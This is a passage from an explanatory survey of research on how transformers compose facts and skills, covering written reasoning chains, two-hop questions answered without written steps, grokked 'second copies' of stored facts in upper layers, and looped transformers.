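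A model can therefore solve every training problem with routing that is too weak for longer ones. When accuracy drops on long chains, the model may have the skills and the right general method but attend too weakly to the statement it needs. However, the proof makes the routing easy to learn by restricting training to the two blocks of attention weights that can match one variable name with another.

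### Written steps reduce the number of parameters to train

If a written chain mostly reuses existing skills, learning to produce it should require only a small change to the weights. Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) measured something close to the size of that change in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*. They fine-tuned Gemma-3 models on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, with LoRA, a method that freezes each weight matrix W₀ and trains a small addition BA, so that W = W₀ + BA. They paired the same problems with 14 kinds of training text, from bare answers to long explanations. For each kind, they varied the number of trained parameters and recorded the smallest number that reached a common level of accuracy on the training problems, which they call the intrinsic dimensionality.

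The table gives some of the results for the model with 4 billion parameters. The test scores come from training at full size.

| Training text | Trained parameters needed | Accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 5,246 million | 14.9% |
| Filler text, then the answer | 2,730 million | 16.5% |
| One or two sentences of reasoning | 3.9 million | 59.0% |
| Unrestricted reasoning from a larger model | 2.1 million | 67.5% |
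| A program, which a computer then runs | 1.5 million | 62.8% |

Across all 14 kinds of text, those that needed fewer parameters tended to give better results on the original test and several harder versions of it. The rank correlation was 0.93 for this model and 0.75 for one with 1 billion parameters. Text length predicted results poorly, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.24.

The content of the chain mattered. When half of the short chains led to wrong answers, the number of parameters rose from 3.9 million to 2,730 million. Filler text barely helped, although it also gave the model extra passes before its answer. Filler does help on some other tasks. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes models that solved complex problems after writing only dots. The dots contained no intermediate results for the models to use, so extra passes sometimes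 help in another way.

The large figures in the first two rows don't mean the same thing as the small ones. The threshold for every model was 63% accuracy on the training problems, but the model trained on bare answers got only 15% of the test problems right. It must have memorised many of the training answers, so its 5.2 billion parameters probably reflect the size needed to memorise answers more than the size needed to reason without writing out the steps.

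Writing out the steps also didn't help on some tasks. On a group that included continuing number sequences and counting rectangles, models that answered directly needed the fewest parameters, 0.4 million, and were the most accurate.

### Control as a circuit of its own

One objection is that control also has to be implemented inside the network. If a model has to build a circuit to keep its place in a list, that circuit counts as a new mechanism even though it only routes.

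Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, observed such a circuit form. They trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer on tasks that update a state once for each input. In the parity task, for example, the state records whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. The prompt lists all the inputs and ends with a marker, and the model then writes the states in order, one for each input.

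The resulting circuit, called an iteration head, finds the next input to read by subtracting positions. Suppose there are four inputs, the marker is at position 5, and the model has just written its second state at position 7. The first head attends to the marker and copies its position. The first MLP, together with the weights that form the second head's query, computes 7 − 5 + 1 = 3. The second head then retrieves the third input. The second MLP combines that input with the latest state, which is already in the residual stream, to produce the next state.

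Neither head's role depends on the update rule. Cabannes and colleagues confirmed that the heads matter by changing where they attend. Accuracy stayed perfect when each head was forced to attend only to the positions this account predicts, but fell almost to chance when either head's focus was removed.

This circuit does more than the attention layer in the frozen-MLP analysis, because it has to count. Yet if the MLPs have the usual width, its two layers contain only about 400,000 weights, fewer than the 1.5 to 4 million trained parameters that the effective chains needed in Prasad and colleagues' experiments. A low parameter count therefore doesn't rule out a new control circuit.

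### One circuit for many compositions

The best reply to the objection is that a model needs to build a control circuit only once. With 25 functions there are 625 ordered pairs and 15,625 ordered triples. A network that stored a separate table for each would need a new mechanism every time, but a single control loop can handle them all. Once a model has formed that loop, every later composition that uses it is rerouting.

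Cabannes and colleagues' results support this. After a model had learned to copy its inputs, retraining only the second MLP was enough to reach 100% on parity. In another experiment, a model spent 200 epochs (passes through the training data) on a different arithmetic rule before switching to parity. It reused its iteration head within 30 epochs and learned parity in fewer than 300 epochs overall, while a model trained on parity alone took about 1,000.

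But models don't always build a loop this general. When Cabannes and colleagues made the activation vectors small, some networks found other solutions, such as attending only to every second input. Ramesh and colleagues' models struggled when familiar functions changed places. In Kong and colleagues' work, RL on chains helped most with the functions those chains contained. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) reports that written reasoning gets worse as test problems move further from the training data. However, its harder tests include basic operations that never appeared in training, so the models may have lacked the skills rather than the ability to chain them.

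For large language models, the more important question is whether pretraining has already built the loop. Cabannes and colleagues suggest that code and mathematical text could encourage this, since both contain many step-by-step procedures, but they tested only small networks. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) compares attention heads in larger models before and after training for reasoning, and finds heads that become important only afterwards. But a head can become more important without computing anything new, so the comparison doesn't show whether training built these heads or started using existing ones.

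In *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide behavioural evidence that a model trained on single tasks needs little more to combine them. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-7B on written solutions to single tasks, such as finding the next letter of the alphabet or multiplying a letter's numerical code. A model trained on both tasks in the usual way solved 3.6% of problems that combined them. The researchers then changed some training examples by putting random letters before the written solution, inside tags that marked them as an earlier step. Accuracy on the combined problems rose to 96.3%, although the model had never seen a combined problem.

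Random letters can't teach a model how to pass a result from one task to the next, so they probably taught it only that a solution can begin after other text. Yin and colleagues also trained a separate model on each task, with ordinary solutions, and combined the models' weight changes. The merged model solved 70.4% of the combined problems, so most of what it needed was already available. On two other combinations, models trained on both tasks with ordinary solutions solved 61% and 72% of the problems, and the random letters added only about two points.

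However, the model didn't have to decide whether to continue or when to stop. At test time, Yin and colleagues added a tag after the first solution to make the model begin the second, and they told the system how many steps there would be.

A program outside the network can take over much more of the control. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained a model to write programs that store a long text, split it up and send the pieces to further calls of a language model. Each call then handles a short, familiar kind of problem, while the program keeps track of the results. After RL on short tasks, this system did well on versions 2 to 64 times longer, while a model that read everything itself improved less. RL trained only the top-level decisions, not the answers to the smaller calls, so the gains came from learning how to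 divide the work, which the model still has to know in order to write the program.

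## How do pretrained models answer two-step questions without writing the first step?

A model can complete the sentence "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is" by combining two facts: John Lennon performed the song, and he was married to Yoko Ono. This is a two-hop question, and each fact is a hop. Lennon, who appears in neither the question nor the answer, is the bridge entity. If the model has to answer immediately, it can use the bridge entity only inside the network.

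Models often get a two-step question wrong even when they answer each step correctly on its own. The compositionality gap is the share of these failures among questions whose individual steps the model answers correctly. Press and colleagues described it in GPT-3 models in 2022. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) also reports it in small models trained from scratch, which reached 97% accuracy on single facts but almost zero on two-step questions.

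Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap in newer models and examined what happens inside a model when it succeeds. They used 18 tasks of the form g(f(x)). In one, the model reads the film title "Cape Fear" and must give 1942, the birth year of its director, Martin Scorsese. In another, it reads "bogus" and must give "auténtico", the Spanish for its antonym "authentic". Others use arithmetic, such as adding 10 to 699 and doubling the result. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and a new input, but didn't name the functions.

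Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters failed on 20–100% of the two-step questions whose individual steps it could do, depending on the task. On four representative tasks, this failure rate fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest, which has 405 billion parameters, but it did not improve between 70 billion and 405 billion. Some of these failures probably happened because the models had to guess the task. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added instructions such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the failure rate fell faster with model size, and the 70-billion-parameter model came much closer to eliminating these failures.

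### Looking for the bridge inside the network

At its last layer, a transformer compares the residual stream with a stored vector for each token, called the token's unembedding, and the tokens that match best become the most likely outputs. The logit lens makes the same comparison at earlier layers, ranking the tokens at each one as if the network had stopped there. Khandelwal and Pavlick recorded the reciprocal rank of the intermediate result, which is 1 if the result ranks first and 0.1 if it ranks tenth. They took the highest value across layers as a sign of how compositional the process was. When a task's steps could also be done in the other order, they looked for that order's intermediate result too, such as the translation of "bogus" when the task was to find its antonym and translate it.

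Khandelwal and Pavlick found two kinds of process, which they call compositional and direct. In the antonym task, which was compositional, the antonym became visible in the middle of the network, before its Spanish translation. In the film task, which was direct, the model gave the right birth year without the director ever becoming visible. Most questions fell clearly on one side, with 82% scoring either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. Which process the model used for a task was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22), so both can produce correct answers.

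A visible intermediate result might be a by-product that the model doesn't use. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested this with two runs. One had to give the German for a word's antonym, and the other had to give the Spanish for a different word's antonym. They patched an activation from the German run into the Spanish run. The original Spanish answer lost most of its support, and the Spanish for the first word's antonym gained some. The German run's task didn't involve that Spanish word, so the Spanish run must have translated the antonym it received. This is good evidence that the network passes the result of one operation to another.

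The evidence is weaker for other tasks. The same kind of patch had smaller effects when the model had to name the chief executive or headquarters of the company behind a product. In arithmetic, the patch mainly carried over the final answer from the other run, as if the activation already held it.

### When one shift does both steps

Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the arrangement of a model's token vectors predicts which process the model uses. Each token has one vector when it enters the network (its embedding) and another that the network compares with its output (its unembedding). For some tasks, adding the same vector to every input embedding, an operation called a translation, gives a vector close to the unembedding of the right answer.

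The earlier example of colours and animals shows how this could work. Suppose the network has only two dimensions, and the embeddings of red, blue and green are (1, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 3). If the unembeddings of fox, owl and hen are (4, 2), (5, 3) and (3, 5), then adding (3, 2) turns every colour into the right animal:

(1, 0) + (3, 2) = (4, 2), (2, 1) + (3, 2) = (5, 3), (0, 3) + (3, 2) = (3, 5).

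The network never needs the numbers 3, 5 and 8. But if owl were at (1, 6) and hen at (5, 0), the three colours would need shifts of (3, 2), (−1, 5) and (5, −3). Shifting by their average, about (2.3, 1.3), would take none of the colours to the right animal, so the network would need another method, such as looking up the number.

For each real task, Khandelwal and Pavlick fitted the best single shift on 100 examples and measured how closely it predicted the answers to the rest. Tasks where the shift fitted better showed weaker signs of an intermediate result (r² was 0.65 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama and averaged 0.66 across models). The correlation doesn't show that the network computes its answer by adding this vector. A shift could also fit some tasks well just because their possible answers have similar unembeddings. This is probably true of birth years, so a shift towards "a year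 in the twentieth century" would score well on the film task even if it couldn't pick out 1942.

In the colour example, a model that answers "hen" for green without having seen that pair in training could be using the shift, which doesn't involve f or g. So a correct answer on a new input doesn't show that the model joined two skills, unless we also know that it needed the middle step.

### Does the first hop come too late?

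When a model does use the bridge, the order of its layers could cause the failures. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) proposed that the network sometimes identifies the bridge only after the layers that store the second fact have run. In the colour example, this happens when g sits in an earlier layer than f.

They studied six models with a method called Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a separate prompt that gets the model to describe what the activation represents. For example, an activation from the word "Imagine" might produce a description of John Lennon. In LLaMA 2 with 13 billion parameters and 40 layers, the bridge first appeared at the end of the first hop's subject (here, "Imagine") around layer 8 on average. The answer appeared at the last word of the question around layer 17. Blocking attention between these two positions in the middle layers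 often changed the answer, as we would expect if information about the bridge travels between them.

Patchscopes also revealed bridge entities in early layers where a direct comparison with the vocabulary missed them. Some of the processes that Khandelwal and Pavlick call direct may therefore contain a bridge in a form that the logit lens doesn't detect. They repeated their analysis with another version of Patchscopes and found similar processes, but the correlation with the fitted shifts fell to an r² of 0.30.

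To test whether the model finds the bridge (the answer to the first step) too late, Biran and colleagues took questions that the model got wrong despite knowing both facts. They copied an activation from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position, so that the network could use its early layers again. This back-patching corrected 32–66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position. The weights stayed the same, so in these cases the model already had what it needed to answer correctly once the information was moved.

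However, Biran and colleagues counted a success if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs, so some successes could be luck, particularly when the answer is common. Timing also doesn't explain every failure. In four of the six models, the bridge appeared later in failed questions than in successful ones, but in the other two it appeared slightly earlier. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) later traced many failures to a different stage, in which the model extracts the attribute that a relation such as "spouse" asks for.

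### Answers that appear before the bridge

If models resolve one hop after another, the bridge entity should appear before the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion* by applying Patchscopes to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, using questions of up to four hops that the models answered correctly. On four-hop questions, the final answer became readable in Llama at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity, which became readable at layer 5.6. They call this layer-order inversion.

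In two-hop questions, the bridge appeared at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1, which is the expected order, but individual questions varied a lot. Among Llama questions where both were readable, the answer came before the first bridge in 37% of two-hop, 46% of three-hop and 70% of four-hop questions. The evidence for this reversed order is weaker in GPT-J, where the answer appeared later on average than the first bridge even in four-hop questions.

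If the final answer appears in the network before the bridge, the answer to the first step, the network can't have computed it from the bridge. Liu and colleagues suggest that early layers recall many loosely related facts at once, including candidate answers, and that attention in deeper layers then picks one out. If a question asks for a country's capital, its final words might bring up several capitals before the network has worked out which country is meant. The early candidates seem to matter more in GPT-J, the weaker model, than in Llama. Disrupting early activations near the end of the question hurt GPT-J more than disrupting those at the subject, while in Llama disrupting those at the subject did much more harm.

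Patchscopes is an imperfect measure of when an entity appears, though. An entity may be present before the method can read it, and the noisy output from early layers can name a common country or city by chance. When Liu and colleagues filtered out descriptions that had little to do with the question, the inversion in Llama's four-hop averages shrank but remained. Both processes probably occur, sometimes in the same question.

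This also changes how we should interpret back-patching, which puts a later activation into an early layer. Biran and colleagues take its success as evidence that the bridge arrived too late. Liu and colleagues argue that it strengthens the early recall of the answer. Both explanations predict that back-patching will help, so its success doesn't show which is right.

### Two hops with all the facts in the prompt

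If facts being stored in the wrong layers were the only problem, putting them in the prompt should solve it, because attention can read the prompt at every layer. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) tested this on 64 models trained from scratch, the largest with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text. The prompt gave the birth years of three people. It then stated which of them shared a birth year with each of three new people, and asked when one of the new people was born. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time.

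The 8-billion-parameter transformers answered only about 50% of the questions correctly, compared with 33% for guessing among the three years. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text to the prompt removed most of that advantage. Every other model scored within five percentage points of guessing even without the extra text. If the 8-billion-parameter transformers either followed the link or guessed, they followed it in a share q of cases, where q + (1 − q)/3 = 0.5, which gives q = 0.25, or one question in four.

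In a separate test with five birth years and no links, every model could look up a stated year almost perfectly. So these models could do each lookup but rarely chained two, even when they didn't have to recall facts from their weights. The late arrival of the bridge therefore can't fully explain the compositionality gap, unless reading the prompt a second time also depends on particular layers.

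These are research models that had no training after pretraining. Allen-Zhu recommends adding examples of multi-step reasoning early in pretraining. Production models are much better at this. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables of facts in the prompt and had it answer without writing any steps. When he repeated the question and the tables, it answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop questions.

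### Silent reasoning in frontier models

Greenblatt also tested recall with questions such as "Which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death?" The answer is radon, because Tesla died at 86. Few texts probably mention Tesla's age at death and radon together, so a model is unlikely to have learned a direct association. Greenblatt chose questions with many possible answers, so always guessing the most common one would score below 5%.

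| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt wrote the start of its answer and counted any response that contained reasoning as wrong. He acknowledges a small possibility that Gemini sometimes reasoned without showing it. All the models he tested were at or near chance on four-hop questions.

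Opus and Gemini got these scores with filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, added after the question. Without it, Gemini answered 46% of two-hop questions correctly instead of 60%. This gain is hard to explain if the failures come from finding the bridge in too late a layer, because filler adds positions but no layers, and a result from layer 30 can't reach layer 10 at any of those positions. The extra positions may instead allow more retrievals to run in parallel.

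*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at answering multi-hop questions without a chain of thought. On selected problems where Sol did badly throughout, Astra's results ranged from good to bad. These scores make it much harder to argue that transformers can't combine facts without writing out the steps, but we can't tell from them how the models do it.

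### What a correct answer leaves open

If training raises a model's score on silent two-hop questions, it may have connected the two facts, or it may have strengthened a direct association between the start of the question and the answer. The second possibility is serious for ordinary facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that answers memorised in pretraining can explain much, but not all, of models' success on such questions, and that pretraining text is too hard to filter for a firm conclusion.

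The same doubt applies to the model that learned a new capital for Spain but still answered "Madrid" when asked for the capital of Picasso's country. It might have used a second copy of the old fact, or it might link Picasso directly to Madrid. Replacing Spain with France inside the network, while leaving Picasso in the question, would help to separate these explanations. The answer should move towards "Paris" if the model uses the bridge, but remain "Madrid" if it relies on the direct link.

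## Why can silent composition need a second copy of the same knowledge?

In a single pass, a network can't look up a second fact stored below the layer where it finishes the first step. Reordering the facts doesn't solve this in general, because the same fact can be the first step of one question and the second step of another. Suppose Ann's boss is Bob, Bob's boss is Carl and Carl's best friend is Ann. To answer every two-step question about these people, the network would need to store Ann's boss in a lower layer than Bob's boss, Bob's boss lower than Carl's best friend, and Carl's best friend lower than Ann's boss, which is impossible if each fact is stored in only one place.

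Besides writing down the first step, a network can solve this problem by keeping a second copy of the facts in its higher layers. Training would have to put that copy there, so it is the best candidate for new structure that composition requires.

### A copy that forms during training

The idea of a second copy goes back to Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They invented 2,000 entities, gave each one 20 random relations to others, and trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on these 40,000 facts. The training data also included two-step questions with answers, built from only 95% of the facts (the practised facts). The other 5% (the isolated facts) appeared only as single facts.

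In one run, the network fitted over 99% of its training examples within about 14,000 steps, but up to that point it correctly answered at most 9.2% of new two-step questions about practised facts. After roughly 50 times as much training, it answered almost all of them correctly. Researchers call this late improvement grokking. On two-step questions about isolated facts, accuracy stayed at zero even after 2 million steps, and larger networks did no better.

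Wang and colleagues then used the logit lens and patching to trace how the network answered. After grokking, the lower layers retrieved the bridge entity and stored it at the position of the first relation. The upper layers, from the fifth on, combined it with the second relation and retrieved the second fact. The bridge was already readable at that position when grokking began, but its effect on the answer was small and grew strongly during grokking. Wang and colleagues conclude that the network first memorised the composed answers and later built the second step in its upper layers.

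They explain the change by how much each solution has to store. This run had 273,600 composed examples, or 7.2 for every practised fact. Memorising everything means storing these and the 40,000 facts, a total of 313,600 items. The two-step circuit needs the 40,000 facts in the lower layers and at most another 38,000 in the upper ones. Weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training, favours the solution that stores less. Stronger weight decay did make grokking faster, and so did more composed examples per fact.

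The same reasoning explains the failure on isolated facts. These facts never served as the second step in training, so nothing rewarded the network for copying them into the upper layers. When Wang and colleagues looked inside the network during these failures, they found the right bridge and the right second relation in their usual places, with only the second lookup missing.

Wang and colleagues also trained networks to compare two entities, for example by age. This task needs two facts as well, but neither lookup depends on the other, so the networks retrieved both at the same time in their lower layers. They succeeded on isolated facts too. The difficulty therefore seems to come from needing one fact to look up the other, rather than from combining two facts.

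### Learning the second step one fact at a time

*How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao et al., 2025) tested the two positions separately. With enough training, the networks could use an isolated fact as the first step of a question, as long as the second step was a practised fact. They never learned to use an isolated fact as the second step, even when the first was a practised fact.

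In another experiment, Ye and colleagues removed every training question that used certain facts as the second step. The network then failed on new questions that needed those facts as the second step, although it still used them correctly as the first step. Facts that appeared more often as the second step became usable there earlier in training.

This is strong evidence against the idea that these networks only reroute existing mechanisms. If training had built one general connection from the first lookup to a shared store of facts, that connection would have worked for every fact. Instead, the network could use a fact in the second lookup only after training on it in that position.

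Ye and colleagues also found that being able to read the bridge is weak evidence that the network uses it. While the network was still only memorising, the logit lens recovered the bridge for practised facts 92% of the time, but the network answered almost no new questions correctly.

### Measuring how much the network stores

If composition requires two copies of each fact, it should use more of a model's storage capacity. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, tested this without looking at activations. They started from Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that a well-trained transformer can hold about 2 bits of factual information per parameter.

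A fact carries about 20 bits if its answer is one of roughly a million equally likely options, because 2²⁰ is about a million. A million such facts contain about 20 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, storing them once takes 10 million parameters and storing them twice takes 20 million. A network with 12 million parameters could learn all the facts but would not have room for the second copy needed to compose them all silently.

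Johnston and colleagues trained networks of 250,000 to 15 million parameters on up to 250,000 fictional people, each with 17 relations to other people and four properties such as a birth city. They calculated how much information each network must contain to answer as well as it did if it stored every fact once, stored every fact twice, or memorised each two-step answer separately. Memorising the answers would take about 17 times as much space as storing the facts once. The assumption that every fact was stored twice gave the best match to 2 bits per parameter. Networks that wrote out the first step held more than two-copy storage would allow, and came close to what a single copy would predict.

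The match isn't exact, because the networks in this experiment held only about 1.6 bits per parameter on single facts. Counting two copies puts the best silent networks near 2 bits per parameter, and counting one would put them near 1, so two copies fits better, but not by much. Some of the space may also have gone to memorised answers.

Tests on new questions support the same conclusion. Johnston and colleagues removed particular people, relations or facts from one position in the two-step training questions but kept them in the single-step questions. The silent networks failed in every such case and succeeded only when the missing item was a complete question. However, linear probes could barely recover the bridge from the activations, even in networks that composed well. These networks may encode the bridge in a form that a linear probe can't read.

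They also found that networks don't always learn to compose facts instead of memorising answers. With only four relations per person, some small networks used up their capacity memorising two-step answers and never learned the single facts properly. They had enough capacity for composition, but reaching it would have required first losing answers they had memorised.

### New facts in large language models

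We might not learn much about language models from networks trained from scratch on invented symbols. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on English sentences about fictional couples. For example, a model learned that Russ is married to Hay and, separately, that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training data included 693 such pairs of facts, each in 30 wordings. For 450 of the pairs, it also included the two-step question, such as where Russ's spouse was born, both with and without written reasoning.

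On the remaining pairs, the models did well when they wrote out the first step but no better than chance when they had to answer directly, even though they recalled the individual facts. These pairs correspond to Wang and colleagues' isolated facts, so this is the result we would expect if the second copy were missing.

The models did better in three other settings:

| Where the two facts came from | Silent two-step answers |
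|---|---|
| Separate training documents | chance |
| The same training document | above chance |
| The prompt | above chance |
| One from fine-tuning, one from pretraining | about 20% correct |

A model doesn't need a second copy to compose two facts that appeared in the same training document, because training can link Russ directly to Showing. It also doesn't need one when the facts are in the prompt, because attention can read them at any layer.

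In the last row, the models learned a new first fact, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, and had to combine it with something they already knew, such as who created that language. They recalled the new facts over 99% of the time and the old ones about 65% of the time, so 20% is about a third of what perfect composition would have achieved. Balesni and colleagues were surprised that one old fact made such a difference. The likely reason is that pretraining had already stored the old fact where it could serve as a second step. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) cites related work in which the second step relied on late MLP layers of a pretrained model.

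### Being in a later layer isn't enough

Balesni and colleagues also tried to put the facts in the right order. They trained the first facts into layers 0–12 of Llama and the second facts into layers 12–24, then trained all the layers on two-step questions. Accuracy on new questions stayed at chance. They also point out that if facts were spread randomly over the layers, half of the pairs would be in the right order, so accuracy should be about 50%.

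Balesni and colleagues suggest that the problem is the bridge, the entity that connects the two facts. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to represent Hay as something to output, but when it learns where Hay was born, it learns to start from Hay as a word in the prompt. Nothing in training makes these two representations match, so a fact in a later layer also has to be in a form that the first step can use.

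In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for this mismatch in networks like those of Wang and colleagues. On single facts, the lower layers had already computed the answer by layer 5. The remaining layers only turned it into an output, and a linear function could predict almost exactly how they did so. On two-step questions, those same layers also had to combine the bridge with the second relation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on single facts leads the upper layers to pass answers on rather than look anything up.

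Zhang and colleagues then retrained only the upper layers on the isolated facts, giving them the internal vectors for an entity and a relation instead of the words. This greatly improved accuracy on two-step questions that needed those facts for the second step, although the retraining included no two-step questions. They present this as teaching the upper layers to reason. But the retraining also stored the missing facts in the upper layers in a form that can be retrieved with the internal vector for the bridge entity, which is the copy that Wang and colleagues said was missing. The two explanations are therefore closer than they seem, because training has to both store the facts there and make them retrievable this way.

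An ordinary transformer can sometimes learn this without direct changes to its layers. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, also trained their network on every fact with a meaningless token in front, which moved the fact to the positions of the second step in a two-step question. In a small world of 200 entities, the network then answered two-step questions about isolated facts perfectly, although it had never seen those facts in a chain.

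Training on the isolated facts in the shifted format worked only if the practised facts appeared in that format too, and the network still needed composed examples that used the practised facts. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the practised facts connect the new format to the circuit for the second step, and that the isolated facts then use the same circuit. If so, the network may have copied the isolated facts into its upper layers after all. Their experiments measured accuracy, which can't show where the network stores a fact. They do show that the failure isn't a fixed limit of the architecture, though the training has to cover the facts one by one. When only some of the isolated facts appeared in the shifted format, the network succeeded only partly.

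### Right answers without a second lookup

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, found another way to get correct answers about isolated facts. They trained networks only on single facts and on examples, which they call the identity bridge, in which the network had to repeat each bridge entity. This training was enough for the networks to perform well on simple two-step questions, even though it included no composed examples.

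It also worked in a model with a single layer, which has no later layer for a second lookup. This model gives every input token a list of scores for the possible outputs, adds up the lists, and picks the output with the highest total. In the example of colours and animals, training gives the token 3 a high score for "fox", from table g, and a high score for "3", from the repetition. It also gives red a high score for "3", from table f. Training tends to find solutions in which tokens with similar requirements share structure, so red's list comes to resemble that of 3, and its score for "fox" rises somewhat. When the prompt is for an animal, that increase determines the answer.

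Lin and colleagues proved, for a simplified version of the task, that this model gets the two-step answers right only with the repetition examples. Without those examples, the token 3 never has to produce "3", so it has no output in common with red.

The network forms a direct link from red to fox without ever seeing the two together. This link needs no copy of g and no route from f to g. Correct answers on isolated facts in the earlier experiments therefore don't prove that a network did two lookups. But the shortcut became less accurate as Lin and colleagues increased the number of possible chains per entity, and Venuto and Venuto got no composition from the same method in their more complex task.

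Something similar may happen in large models. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on single facts and gave them prompts that skipped the middle step, such as one saying that a novel, rather than its author, "was born in the city of". When fine-tuning had made the model's two-step answer correct, it had also made that answer more likely after the incomplete prompt.

### Using the same layers twice

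A network doesn't need a second copy if it can run the same layers again. A looped transformer does this by feeding the output of a stack of layers back into the bottom of the stack, with the same weights on every pass. A fact stored in layer 3 is therefore available again on the second pass, after the network has found the bridge.

Wang and colleagues gave the top four layers of their network the same weights as the bottom four, and the network slowly learned to answer two-step questions about isolated facts. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports the same kind of success with four layers applied repeatedly. In the version by Zhang and colleagues, accuracy was 97% when only the second fact was isolated and 84% when both were. On English text built from a database of real facts, these figures fell to 79% and 66%.

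Sharing weights helps because it pushes the network to represent the bridge the same way as an ordinary input. Zhang and colleagues compared the bridge's representation in the middle of the network with the same entity's representation near the input. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the similarity was 0.81 with shared weights and about 0 without.

Sharing weights makes reuse possible but doesn't guarantee it. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught 2,000 new facts to networks with shared weights that had already learned to compose. The networks could quickly use a new fact as the first step of a question. When the new fact came second, they found the right bridge but failed to reach the answer. The weights that held the new fact were available on both passes, so a missing copy can't explain this failure.

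He and colleagues also question the link between grokking and the two-step circuit. When they added composed examples for the isolated facts, the networks developed the same internal path within about 300,000 steps, compared with about a million without them. They argue that the path exists early for practised facts, and that long training mainly extends it to more facts. In another condition, accuracy rose late, as in grokking, but the bridge never became readable in the middle layers. These networks couldn't combine newly learned facts with old ones, which suggests they had learned a different solution. The logit lens alone couldn't have established this, because a network might use a bridge that the method can't read.

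### What looped models can do by late 2026

Zhang and Chen tested looped models under harder conditions in November 2026. They used two separate sets of 500 entities and drew the composed training examples from only one set. Each fact in that set had two composed examples, compared with about seven to thirteen in the earlier successes with shared weights. A plain looped model and an ordinary eight-layer network each correctly answered at most 1.2% of questions about the other set.

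*DiscoLoop* (2026) had proposed improving the model by converting its prediction after the first pass back into a word vector and adding that vector to the input of the second pass. This had worked in its original setting, but it too scored at most 1.2% here. Zhang and Chen attribute this to a shortcut in which the second pass can copy the first pass's prediction at the answer position. When they removed the added vector at that position in the original setting, accuracy was 97% and 100% in two runs.

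They built Baton, a family of models that puts the converted bridge in a separate slot instead. The table shows the average accuracy of the most consistent version on two-step questions about entities that never served as a bridge in training.

| Model | Trained to predict only the answer | Trained to predict every token |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loop, eight-layer network, DiscoLoop | 1.2% or less | 1.2% or less |
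| Baton | 99% at its peak, 99% at the end | 78% at its peak, 49% at the end |
| Baton, with the bridge left as an internal vector | 2% | 3% or less at the end |

The last row is the most useful for judging whether a second copy is needed. When trained only on answers, this model still identified the correct bridge at least 99.9% of the time, and it used the same weights for both lookups. It failed because the bridge reached those weights in a different form from the one they were trained on.

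The right-hand column matters for language models because they learn to predict every token. One Baton version failed completely under this kind of training because the position that had to find the bridge also had to predict the next word of the question. The version in the table avoids this conflict, but its accuracy still declined after an early peak. By the end it still recalled both single facts and usually found the bridge, so it was losing the ability to do the second lookup. Zhang and Chen removed several features of the training signal, but the decline remained. In one setting they eliminated it by training on only the answers of the two-step sentences, but they don't know why the other tokens cause it.

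Pretrained looped models show more directly what changes between passes. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (Mu and Wang, 2026) studied two Ouro models, which run their layers four times on each token. Each prompt listed who had which box and which colour was in each box, followed by a question such as what colour was in Bob's box. The larger model, with 2.6 billion parameters, chose the correct colour out of four 65% of the time after one pass and 99.5% after three.

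Mu and Wang took questions that this model got wrong on the first pass but right on the third. They copied the third pass's attention queries, which determine what each head attends to, into the first pass at the final position. This corrected 97% of the errors, while queries from a different question corrected only 21%, about what guessing would give. The weights are the same on every pass, so the two lookups differ only in what the heads attend to. This is a very clear case of rerouting, but the facts were in the prompt, so the model didn't have to retrieve the second fact from its weights. On natural questions, the effect was smaller in this model and absent in one with 1.4 billion parameters.

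### Does a second copy count as a new mechanism?

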